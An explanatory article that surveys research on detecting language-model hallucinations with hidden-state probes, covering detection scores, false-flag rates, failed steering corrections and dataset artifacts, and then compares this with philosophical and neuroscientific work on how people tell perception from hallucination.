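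Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's weights. The adapters change the hidden states to make false entities easier to detect, so this version's results do not show what the original states contained. They can also damage the model. With the researchers' default light restraint, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered Llama 3.1 8B to the original in only 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty on changes to the output probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the AUROC by only about 0.004.

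### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for the two Llama models on about 25,000 labelled answers from those two models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The training data did not include HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of mathematical problems. MATH solutions have no entities to score, so the researchers used the highest token score in the whole solution instead.

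| Test set | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe also outperformed semantic entropy on long answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with an AUROC of 0.85 on LongFact compared with 0.72. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did slightly better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.92.

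Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage on long answers because they can often continue in many true ways. To score an entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer just before it, sampled ten continuations and clustered them by meaning. After "She also wrote", the ten samples might name ten real books by the same author, and the entropy would be at its maximum even though none of them is an error. Token probability has the same weakness, so part of the probe's lead comes from the baselines' difficulty with open-ended text.

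The TriviaQA scores are also inflated because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions whose five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which removed the borderline cases.

Probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones, while those trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the best on short ones. Results on trivia questions may therefore overstate how well a probe would do on a long report.

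A live monitor's task is also harder than the one these scores measure. The AUROC for long answers covers only entities that Claude had already marked, and excludes any flags the probe raises elsewhere in the text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower at locating each false token than at classifying a whole response. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes locate false tokens better than linear ones, whereas Aiersilan found almost no difference between the two on short statements.

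The scores combine hesitant and confident errors, so they don't measure how well the probe catches confident ones. Token probability had a low AUROC, which means the model gave many false entities about the same probability as true ones, and the probe must have caught some of these. But the probe is probably worse at catching false relations between familiar names, which resemble the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

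### Cost and the unit of detection

The linear probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation to generating an answer. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra continuations for every entity and comparing them. Checking an answer against the web takes even more work, since one sentence can contain tens of claims and each may need several searches.

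Han and colleagues' factuality probes (2025) also read hidden states, but they give each claim a single score, so Gupta and Buscaldi left them out of a token-by-token comparison. Scoring whole claims can catch a false claim in which every name is real, but the system has to wait until the claim is complete and often has to extract it from the surrounding text first. An AUROC for claims cannot be compared directly with one for entities, because the two approaches count different things.

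### How many flags are right

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones raises 40 + 95 = 135 flags. Only 40 of these, or 30%, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of claims that are false, R is the share of false claims the detector catches and F is the share of true claims it flags. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same detector would raise 240 flags and 67% of them would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are.

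The detectors for Llama 3.3 70B were somewhat weaker than the one in this example. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the true entities in LongFact, the probe with adapters flagged 72% of the false ones, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. If 50 of 1,000 entities were false, 27%, 25% and 17% of the flags would be correct, respectively. An answer with 40 true entities would have about four of them flagged as false.

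Raising the threshold makes flags more reliable but lets more errors through. If the detector in the example caught only 50% of the false claims but flagged only 2% of the true ones, it would raise 44 flags, of which 25, or 57%, would be right. It would also miss 25 errors instead of 10. The better threshold depends on how bad it is to miss an error compared with checking a claim. If missing an error is k times as bad, a claim is worth checking when its probability of being false exceeds 1/k, which is 2% when k is 50. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

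Even a detector whose flags are wrong 70% of the time can be useful if a flag only triggers a web search. In the original example, 135 searches would find 40 of the 50 errors, whereas checking everything would take 1,000 searches. False flags do more harm when they trigger a warning to the reader, because people may learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

Withholding the answer has a greater drawback, because it also removes many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by stopping the model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B went from attempting 76.1% of the questions to attempting 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from about 212 to 96. They conclude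 that losing about half the correct answers makes the method impractical for now.

### Detecting an error without repairing it

Replacing a false detail with the right one would be better than withholding the answer. One way to try this is to steer the model along the direction that a probe has found. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models and 500 questions from TriviaQA.

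They recorded each model's hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the next four positions, and trained linear probes on these states to predict whether the answer would be wrong. To steer the model, they took the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers and added a multiple of it at the end of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six multiples, from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

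| Model | Parameters | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, probe | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
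| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The probes were also poor detectors, and token probability did better in all five of the larger models. The gap for Pythia-6.9B is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 in its table. The probes' one advantage is that they can flag a question before the model writes anything, which could, for example, trigger a search for sources first.

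Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only short answers and one kind of intervention, applied at a single position and in one layer at a time. Six of the seven models had no instruction tuning, and none had more than 7 billion parameters.

A rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that it stayed at zero when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, but resampling should correct some wrong answers even without steering. They don't report how often steering changed the answers at all, or results for a random direction of the same length. The steering may have been too weak to have an effect, or strong enough to ruin the text.

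Other studies support the general pattern. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined errors in written-out reasoning and did include random directions as a control. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one, and in the largest category it changed the model's behaviour in none of 726 cases. However, steering along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases in another category. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) likewise reports that, on medical questions, probes could read a signal but targeted steering could not use it to correct answers.

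Some attempts have worked better. In *HACK*, steering repaired a minority of errors on questions whose answers the model knew. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, cite earlier work in which probe-guided steering repaired some errors about which items in a prompt belong together. They find that in Pythia models, the benefit was negligible early in training and grew later.

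### Why a readable signal may not repair the answer

A probe can use anything that correlates with errors, even if it doesn't affect the answer. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is high when a question is obscure, and another determines which of two names the model writes. The model makes more errors on obscure questions, so a probe that reads only the first entry will predict errors fairly well. Lowering that entry lowers the probe's error score, but the model still writes the same name because the second entry hasn't changed.

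*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for problems in which the researchers had corrupted an earlier value. When they removed the corrupted value, the probe signalled an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion.

Even if the model does use the direction, correcting an error takes more information than detecting it. The probe only has to distinguish right from wrong, but a correction has to supply a particular name or date. Adding the same list of numbers to every hidden state cannot supply a different missing birthday for each person. At best, it could make the model more likely to give a right answer it has already retrieved, or make it decline to answer, as Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature did. This would explain why steering in *HACK* repaired more errors on questions the model could answer. It also fits the results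 that Ravulapalli and Chadha cite, where the prompt contains the information needed for the right answer.

The direction may also overlap with others that the model needs. In the medical study, 88% of the difference the researchers tried to use was not specific to the kind of error they targeted, and some interventions lowered accuracy by up to 12.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest overlap as one possible explanation but do not claim to have established it.

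A model may still use information when steering fails to change its output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, found that pushing the hidden state along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing the whole state with one from another sentence changed the output in certain layers. The state therefore affected the output, even though the probe's direction was the wrong way to change it.

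Probes can also reduce errors indirectly, through training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which one probe finds factual details in an answer and another judges whether they are false. The system then tries changes to the suspect details and uses the probes to reward the better ones, which teaches the language model to make fewer errors. Obeso and colleagues noticed a milder effect by accident, which they report as anecdotal. Some of their models with lightly restrained adapters became more cautious, and one gave a wrong answer and then said it could not confirm it.

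### Detectors for the largest models

Only the developer of a closed commercial model can build a detector of this kind for it. Developers have had some part in the published research. Meta employed most of the researchers behind *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which deals with detecting false statements in long answers without consulting outside sources. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported Arditi's work on the entity probes. The largest model in Arditi's study was Llama 3.3 70B, so the results may not carry over to the much larger commercial models.

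Outsiders can instead feed a closed model's text to an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. This worked well among the five models that Obeso and colleagues tested, but every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model may state true facts that the smaller one has never learned, which could lead the probe to flag them as false.

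## What hidden states add to the visible answer

If a probe on one model can find errors in text that another model wrote, some of the evidence must be in the text. Some of it may also be in the text when a probe reads the model that wrote the answer. A high AUROC shows that the probe ranks answers well, but someone without the hidden states might rank them just as well from the question, the wording and the token probabilities. For a monitor, the important measure is how much detection improves when the hidden states are added to this visible information.

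Hidden states contain no information beyond the text and the model's weights, since anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the tokens so far can recompute them exactly. How much they add therefore depends on how well the comparison method uses the text. A method that only counts words will miss much of what a large language model would detect, so hidden states can look valuable just because the comparison method was weak.

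### Five blocks of visible information

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to the visible answer for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as right. The second task has multiple-choice questions with four options.

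The visible information falls into five blocks: the identifier or option letter, the form of the answer (such as its length), its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. For each block, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, to predict errors. A second logistic regression then combined the five scores. Finally, they refitted this second stage with a sixth score, from a linear probe on a hidden state about 70% of the way through the network. The incremental value is

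gain = AUROC(all six scores) − AUROC(five visible scores).

The second stage learns only from scores for answers that the first-stage classifiers were not trained on. Otherwise, a classifier using a large block of features could memorise its training answers and look more reliable than it is.

| Model and task | Visible | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
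| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response included | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

All five gains have 95% confidence intervals above zero. The hidden state alone detected invented identifiers much better than wrong choices, but it added far less for identifiers than for choices.

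The last row shows how the gain depends on what the baseline includes. At first, the text block for multiple choice contained only the wording of the chosen option. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but Llama's replies had a median length of 886 characters. Adding the full reply to the text block cut Llama's gain by about a third and hardly changed Qwen's. The text classifier used only counts of words and short letter sequences, so a classifier that could interpret Llama's explanations might reduce the gain further.

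A weak baseline can greatly exaggerate the gain from hidden states. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose from 0.0289 to 0.2567, even though detection got worse. The AUROC for everything combined fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251, but the visible baseline fell much further, to 0.5684. Combining blocks can also lower the score slightly. For Qwen, the generation signals alone scored 0.8256, slightly more than all five visible blocks together, and the gain over them is only 0.0231.

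These figures cover hesitant and confident errors together. Li and colleagues planned to break down the identifier results by token probability, which might have shown whether hidden states add more when the model is confident, but a fault in the probability data made that analysis unusable.

### Why a small gain does not mean an empty state

An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so no signal could have improved Qwen's identifier baseline by more than 0.0111. This gap is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that the baseline ranks in the wrong order. Out of 10,000 such pairs, the visible baseline misranks 111 and the combined detector 95, a reduction of about one-seventh. On multiple choice, the number falls from 1,802 to 1,513, or by about one-sixth. By this rough measure, the hidden state helped almost as much on identifiers as on multiple choice, although the gain in AUROC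 was 18 times smaller on identifiers.

The baseline was so strong because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen. Li and colleagues kept all answers to one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, but the same identifier could appear in answers to different prompts. A classifier trained on an invented identifier could therefore recognise it in the test data. The probe could do the same, because it read the hidden states of the identifier's own tokens. A hidden state can therefore carry a lot of information about errors but add little if the visible answer already provides it.

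Li and colleagues could not fully separate the identifiers because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of Qwen's answers into one group, so they divided the identifiers into five blocks, redefined the labels and hidden states for each block, and tested on one block at a time. The visible baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285, almost the same as Qwen's gain on multiple choice. The new labels make this a different prediction task, but the result would be expected if the ceiling had limited the measured gain from the hidden state.

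The gain also depends on the choice of probe. When Li and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, Qwen's gain on multiple choice dropped from 0.0289 to 0.0045, although the hidden states were the same. Some of the small network's training runs had not converged. For identifiers, they turned each one into a statement that it exists and probed the model as it processed the statement. This raised the AUROC of the hidden state alone from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain reached only 0.0043.

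### Datasets that give the answer away

A probe can learn other shortcuts from how a dataset was built, especially when the right and wrong answers come from different writers. If the right answers were all two words long and the wrong ones were full sentences, a detector that measured only length would have an AUROC of 1 on that dataset but be useless on answers that a model wrote itself.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for such artifacts by testing 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. In four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the model reads answers that come with the dataset, and the prompt contains both the right and the wrong one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated and labelled afterwards.

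Their main control scores each answer by how closely its wording matches the reference answer, without using the language model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector scored within 0.05 of this control, they treated its result as a possible artifact. They also shuffled the labels to check that high scores fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

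The control shows that wording alone can separate right from wrong answers in some datasets, but it doesn't prove that a particular probe relied on wording. It also uses the reference answer, which a real monitor would not have. In a more direct test, the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. The test used DRIFT, a linear probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on the changes in hidden states between upper layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 on the dataset's answers to 0.62 on the model's own. This may be partly because a model's own errors are harder to detect than those ChatGPT wrote for the dataset. Whatever the reason, the original score greatly overstated how well the probe would work as a monitor.

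The table gives the AUROCs on the three datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider most informative. The single-layer probe follows Azaria and Mitchell's method.

| Dataset | Wording control | DRIFT | Single-layer probe | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On HaluBench, both probes clearly outscored the wording control, and each averaged 0.88 across twelve models. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to source passages, they did no better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that much of the reported progress comes from dataset artifacts, and that trained probes on upper layers are the main exception.

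Some of their figures conflict, so the details are less certain than the general warning. A diagram puts the wording control at about 0.50 on HaluBench, but the results table gives 0.77. The higher figure would mean that wording explains a good part of the probes' success there too. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the same table lists 0.78 for a method based on how much hidden states vary between repeated answers. The single-layer probe also scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, which is odd if wording gives away the answers in that dataset.

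### Recognising hard questions

Using a model's own answers removes differences in who wrote them, but a probe can still succeed by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each. Easy questions then account for 64% of the right answers but only 17% of the wrong ones. A detector that gives every answer to an easy question a score of 1, and every answer to a hard question a score of 0, has an AUROC of

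0.5 + (0.64 − 0.17)/2, or about 0.74.

It achieves this without using anything about the individual answers.

Researchers can test whether a detector relies only on question difficulty by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing a right answer with a wrong one. Such a detector would give both answers the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. To do better, it must detect a difference between the two attempts.

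Recognising difficulty is still useful for a monitor, because answers to hard questions need more checking. But it isn't evidence that the hidden state distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one to the same question. The comparison within questions is also limited, because it requires at least one right and one wrong answer to each question. It therefore leaves out every question to which the model always gives the same wrong answer.

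### Signals during written reasoning

Reasoning models write out long workings before their final answer, and often reach one answer, recheck it and try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states predict which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split the workings at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece.

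For a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on school arithmetic, 0.80 on competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On MATH, the probe was also used to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had reached it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% at its peak. About 77% of the pieces contained a right answer, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best.

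These scores compare answers across problems, and the main experiments include no baseline for difficulty or for the visible text. The text could help predict whether an answer is correct. For example, an answer the model has reached three times by different routes is probably more reliable than its first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the reasoning early. When they accepted the first answer that the probe gave a probability above 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With similar token use, a rule that stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the probe. Zhang and colleagues take the reduction in tokens as evidence that the models encode correctness but don't use it efficiently. But the fixed rule stops after the same number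 of answers on every problem, so a score that reflected only difficulty might also beat it, by letting the model work longer on hard problems.

Kirin (2026) controlled for difficulty in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model runs the same layers several times on each token. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times, so a probe can read each layer at four stages. Kirin gave it synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown, and sampled four answers per question.

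An earlier version of the test used the reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe might have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that already contained a conclusion.

On 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. A baseline using only prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.686, so the probe's gain over this baseline was much smaller. Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 harder questions, with a baseline that used six facts about each question, including the correct option, which a real monitor would not have. The table gives each method's AUROC across all questions and how often it scored a right answer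 higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

| Signal | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |
| Fine-tuned text reader | 0.701 | 72% |

Across questions, hidden states did no better than the baseline. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. Within questions, the probe distinguished the correct answer from the incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

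The visible opening words of the two attempts contained much the same signal, however. The text reader in the table is DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. A much simpler classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences got 75% of the pairs right. Kirin cites a 2025 study by Afzal and colleagues in which a probe outperformed a text reader at predicting whether written reasoning would succeed, so Kirin's result may depend on the task and the text reader.

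The probe may respond more to whether reasoning will end too soon than to whether it is correct. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second test, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. If it mainly detects early endings, it would not help with a wrong answer that the model reached slowly.

Kirin could not establish the effect in two other tests. The probe scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 53% of 253 pairs on school arithmetic, and in 57% of 102 pairs on a second version of the model. Both uncertainty intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

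The early probe provided little information beyond agreement between the finished answers. Kirin built a baseline from this agreement, the answers' length and probability, and the question features. Adding the probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold. But among logic answers that agreed with every other readable answer to the same question, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 (interval 0.60 to 0.77). Only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong, and those 36 are the closest the study comes to confident errors. The comparison is across questions, so difficulty could explain some of the probe's success.

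## Perception and the inspection of a network

In the cases so far, researchers could compare a model's outputs with the right answers, but people have no comparable check on their own perception. Someone who seems to see a lemon can touch it or ask a friend, but what they then feel or hear is another experience, which could also be mistaken. Philosophers' long-running arguments about what follows from this help to distinguish what a person can't detect by attending to their own experience from what nobody could detect by measuring that person's brain.

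### The argument from hallucination

On an everyday view, seeing a lemon puts a person in direct contact with it. Naive realists take this literally and hold that the lemon is part of the experience, which could not have occurred without it. A long-standing objection is the argument from hallucination, which Raleigh (2014), in *A New Approach to ‘Perfect’ Hallucinations*, reduces to two premises and a conclusion:

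1. Hallucinations do not essentially involve an external object.
2. Hallucinations and perceptions are the same essential kind of conscious event.
3. Therefore, perceptions do not essentially involve an external object either.

The second premise is the common kind claim, that hallucinations and perceptions are the same kind of event. Raleigh gives the two usual reasons for it. A person may be unable to tell a hallucination from a perception, and the two might involve exactly the same brain activity. Each reason also assumes that experiences alike in that respect must be the same kind of event.

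Raleigh points out that the argument can also be reversed. Someone who accepts the common kind claim but is sure that perceptions involve external objects can conclude that hallucinations involve them too. A few philosophers have defended a similar view, for example by suggesting that a person who hallucinates is aware of a real region of space. Raleigh finds this far-fetched as an account of all hallucinations. Even so, the common kind claim counts against naive realism only if there is an independent reason to trust the argument's first premise more than the naive realist's.

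### The disjunctivist reply

Disjunctivists reject the common kind claim. Their name comes from the philosopher J. M. Hinton's analysis of sentences about how things look, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009). For Hinton, "I seem to see a lemon" means roughly "either I am seeing a lemon, or I am having an illusion or hallucination of one", and does not report an inner event that occurs in both cases.

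Disjunctivists accept that introspection, which is attention to one's own experience, may not reveal that an experience is a hallucination. They deny that this makes the hallucination the same kind of event as a perception. Similarly, a shopkeeper may be unable to tell a genuine banknote from a perfect forgery by looking, but the two still differ in kind because a central bank issued one and a criminal printed the other.

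Their opponents reply that a shared nature is the best explanation of why people can't tell the two experiences apart. As Patel recounts in *Of the Perfect and the Ordinary*, the disjunctivist M. G. F. Martin answers that some hallucinations may have no character beyond the fact that introspection can't distinguish them from perceptions. This blocks the inference to a shared nature, but it leaves little to say about what such a hallucination is like, and other philosophers dispute whether the idea is tenable.

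Patel questions the assumption, shared by both sides, that people cannot tell perception from hallucination. A person in a machine that produces perfect hallucinations would know they were hallucinating if the researchers told them when the machine was on. Philosophers therefore claim only that people cannot tell the difference by introspection. Patel argues that no account of introspection supports even this narrower claim, and that it is more accurate to say that people usually fail, or in fact fail, to tell the difference.

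The machine also shows that an observer may be able to detect a hallucination that the subject cannot. The researchers know about it because they can see the switch. An observer who looked only at the subject's brain would have less information than the researchers, but perhaps more than the subject.

### How people judge whether a pattern is real

In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) studied ordinary confusions between seeing and imagining. They asked people to imagine a striped pattern, tilted left or right, while looking at flickering noise on a screen. After each of ten trials, participants rated how vivid their mental image was, from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared until it was just about visible. Participants then said whether a pattern had been on the screen or they had only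 imagined it. Each person answered this question only once, because anyone who knew that real patterns could appear would start looking for them.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared three accounts. Let X be the strength of the signal from the screen, V the strength of the mental image and α a weight. A person judges the pattern real if the strength of the percept, P, exceeds a threshold T. The accounts differ in how they calculate P:

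- If the brain keeps the sources separate, P = X.
- If it treats a matching signal as part of the image and discounts it, P = αX − V.
- If it adds the two together, P = V + αX.

In the simulations, T was 2.5. Suppose α is 1 and a real pattern contributes 1. On the third account, an image of strength 1.8 plus the real pattern totals 2.8, which exceeds T, so the person judges it real. An image of strength 2.8 with nothing on the screen gives the same total and the same judgement. Someone with access only to the total could not tell these cases apart.

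The results favoured the third account. Among 272 participants, 41% judged the pattern real when it matched the one they were imagining, compared with 25% when it had the opposite tilt. In the matching condition, people who judged the pattern real rated their own imagery on that trial as more vivid than those who did not (an average of 3.12 compared with 2.16). The second account predicts the reverse of both findings.

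The difference between 41% and 25% may exist partly because Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 36 people who reported a pattern with the wrong tilt. When the real pattern tilted the opposite way from the one a person was imagining, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so the exclusions may have removed people who mistook their own image for a real pattern. The finding about vividness within the matching condition does not depend on this comparison.

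In a second experiment, no pattern ever appeared. Of the 339 people in the final sample, 40 (about 12%) still said one had. Their average vividness rating for that trial was 2.80, compared with 2.29 for those who correctly said they had imagined it.

People with generally more vivid mental imagery more often mistook imagined patterns for real ones, but they also more often mistook real patterns for imagined ones. A single fixed threshold would explain only the first kind of mistake, because stronger imagery should make a person more likely to recognize a real pattern as real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a threshold that separates imagined patterns from real ones.

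Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked whether people have some insight into such mistakes and found that confidence shifted along with the error. The mistakes were therefore confident errors in much the same sense as a language model's. A second-order evaluation, partly separate from the signal behind the judgement, might have lowered people's confidence when imagery had misled them.

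### What an observer can measure in the brain

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) later used brain imaging to look for the signal behind these judgements in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. Participants imagined stripes with a left or right tilt while watching a noisy screen that showed real stripes on half the trials. Their judgements of whether real stripes were present depended on the combined strength of seen and imagined signals in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects. Fluctuations in its activity predicted on which trials people would confuse imagined and real stripes. Activity in a network of frontal regions reflected the yes-or-no judgement.

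This activity predicts what the person will say, which is different from whether a pattern is there. Kumaran and colleagues' probe on Gemma had the same limitation, because it mainly predicted the model's own verdict. A signal that adds imagery to perception also separates them poorly, because a strong mental image can produce the same total as a faint pattern. The evidence so far is correlational. Dijkstra told Scientific American, in *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, that the team planned to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether this changes what people take to be real, but that this is technically very difficult.

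Other measurements show clearer differences between seeing and imagining. In *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception* (2018), researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields and trained a classifier to tell faces from houses. When people saw the pictures, the classifier could tell them apart from 73 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and its accuracy peaked at about 90%. When people imagined them, it took 540 milliseconds from the cue, and accuracy peaked at about 60%. The imagined content was therefore slower to appear and harder to read, but the classifier did not directly sort seen pictures from imagined ones.

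*A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a more direct test by Wadia and colleagues, who recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients with electrodes already implanted for medical reasons. The patients looked at objects and later imagined them. About 40% of the neurons that responded selectively to seen objects became active again during imagery, with a similar code. Yet a decoder could distinguish seeing from imagining using a small number of neurons in the same area.

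The visual system thus contained enough information to distinguish seeing from imagining, even though the two share much of their neural machinery. Fleming and Dijkstra caution that nobody knows what the decoder relied on. The patients were also imagining objects on instruction, so the result does not show that the decoder would detect when someone mistakes a mental image for something real.

There may be no perfectly reliable sign that an experience is imagined. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that imagination is useful because it runs on the system that learned how the world behaves. Someone who imagines turning a sofa to get it through a door needs that knowledge, and storing a separate copy would waste brain resources. Imagined scenes often lack detail, but they can include it when a task needs it. People usually control what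 they imagine, but images can also arise involuntarily, and people exert control over perception too when they pay attention. Detail and control are therefore evidence about the source of an experience, but not proof.

### Hallucinations that no scanner could detect

The common kind claim does not depend on what neuroscientists find about ordinary hallucinations, because philosophers can stipulate that the brain activity matches. In the usual thought experiment, as Raleigh describes it, someone records the signals in a person's optic nerves as they look at a lemon. A machine then replaces the eyes and sends the same signals. If the brain starts in the same state and receives the same signals, every later state will also be the same, so a scanner would give identical readings in the two cases, however precise it was.

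Raleigh does not think such cases refute naive realism. He proposes counting most of them as perceptions because they still relate the person to something outside the brain. He concedes that his proposal can't easily handle cases in which the matching activity arises by chance, with no outside cause, but argues that these are just as much a problem for rival theories.

Real hallucinations rarely resemble those stipulated to involve the same brain activity as perception. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* (2025) describes many that are fragmentary or inconsistent, and many in which people know that what they see isn't there. Raleigh agrees that vivid dreams and drug-induced visions do not reproduce the brain activity of perception. Better measurements might therefore identify real hallucinations reliably, but they could never identify the stipulated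 ones.

### Recording and replaying a network

Several obstacles to measuring a brain don't apply to a neural network. Functional brain scans average activity over many thousands of neurons, and electrodes reach only a few cells. With a language model, researchers can record every hidden state at every layer. They also don't have to rely on the model's self-reports, which may leave out most of its errors, as in Gemma's case.

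A network can also repeat a computation. The same weights, prompt and random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) produce the same hidden states and text, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, which suitable settings can remove. A brain never returns to exactly the same state. Raleigh notes that the person will at least have formed new memories, which is why philosophers sometimes imagine an exact twin instead.

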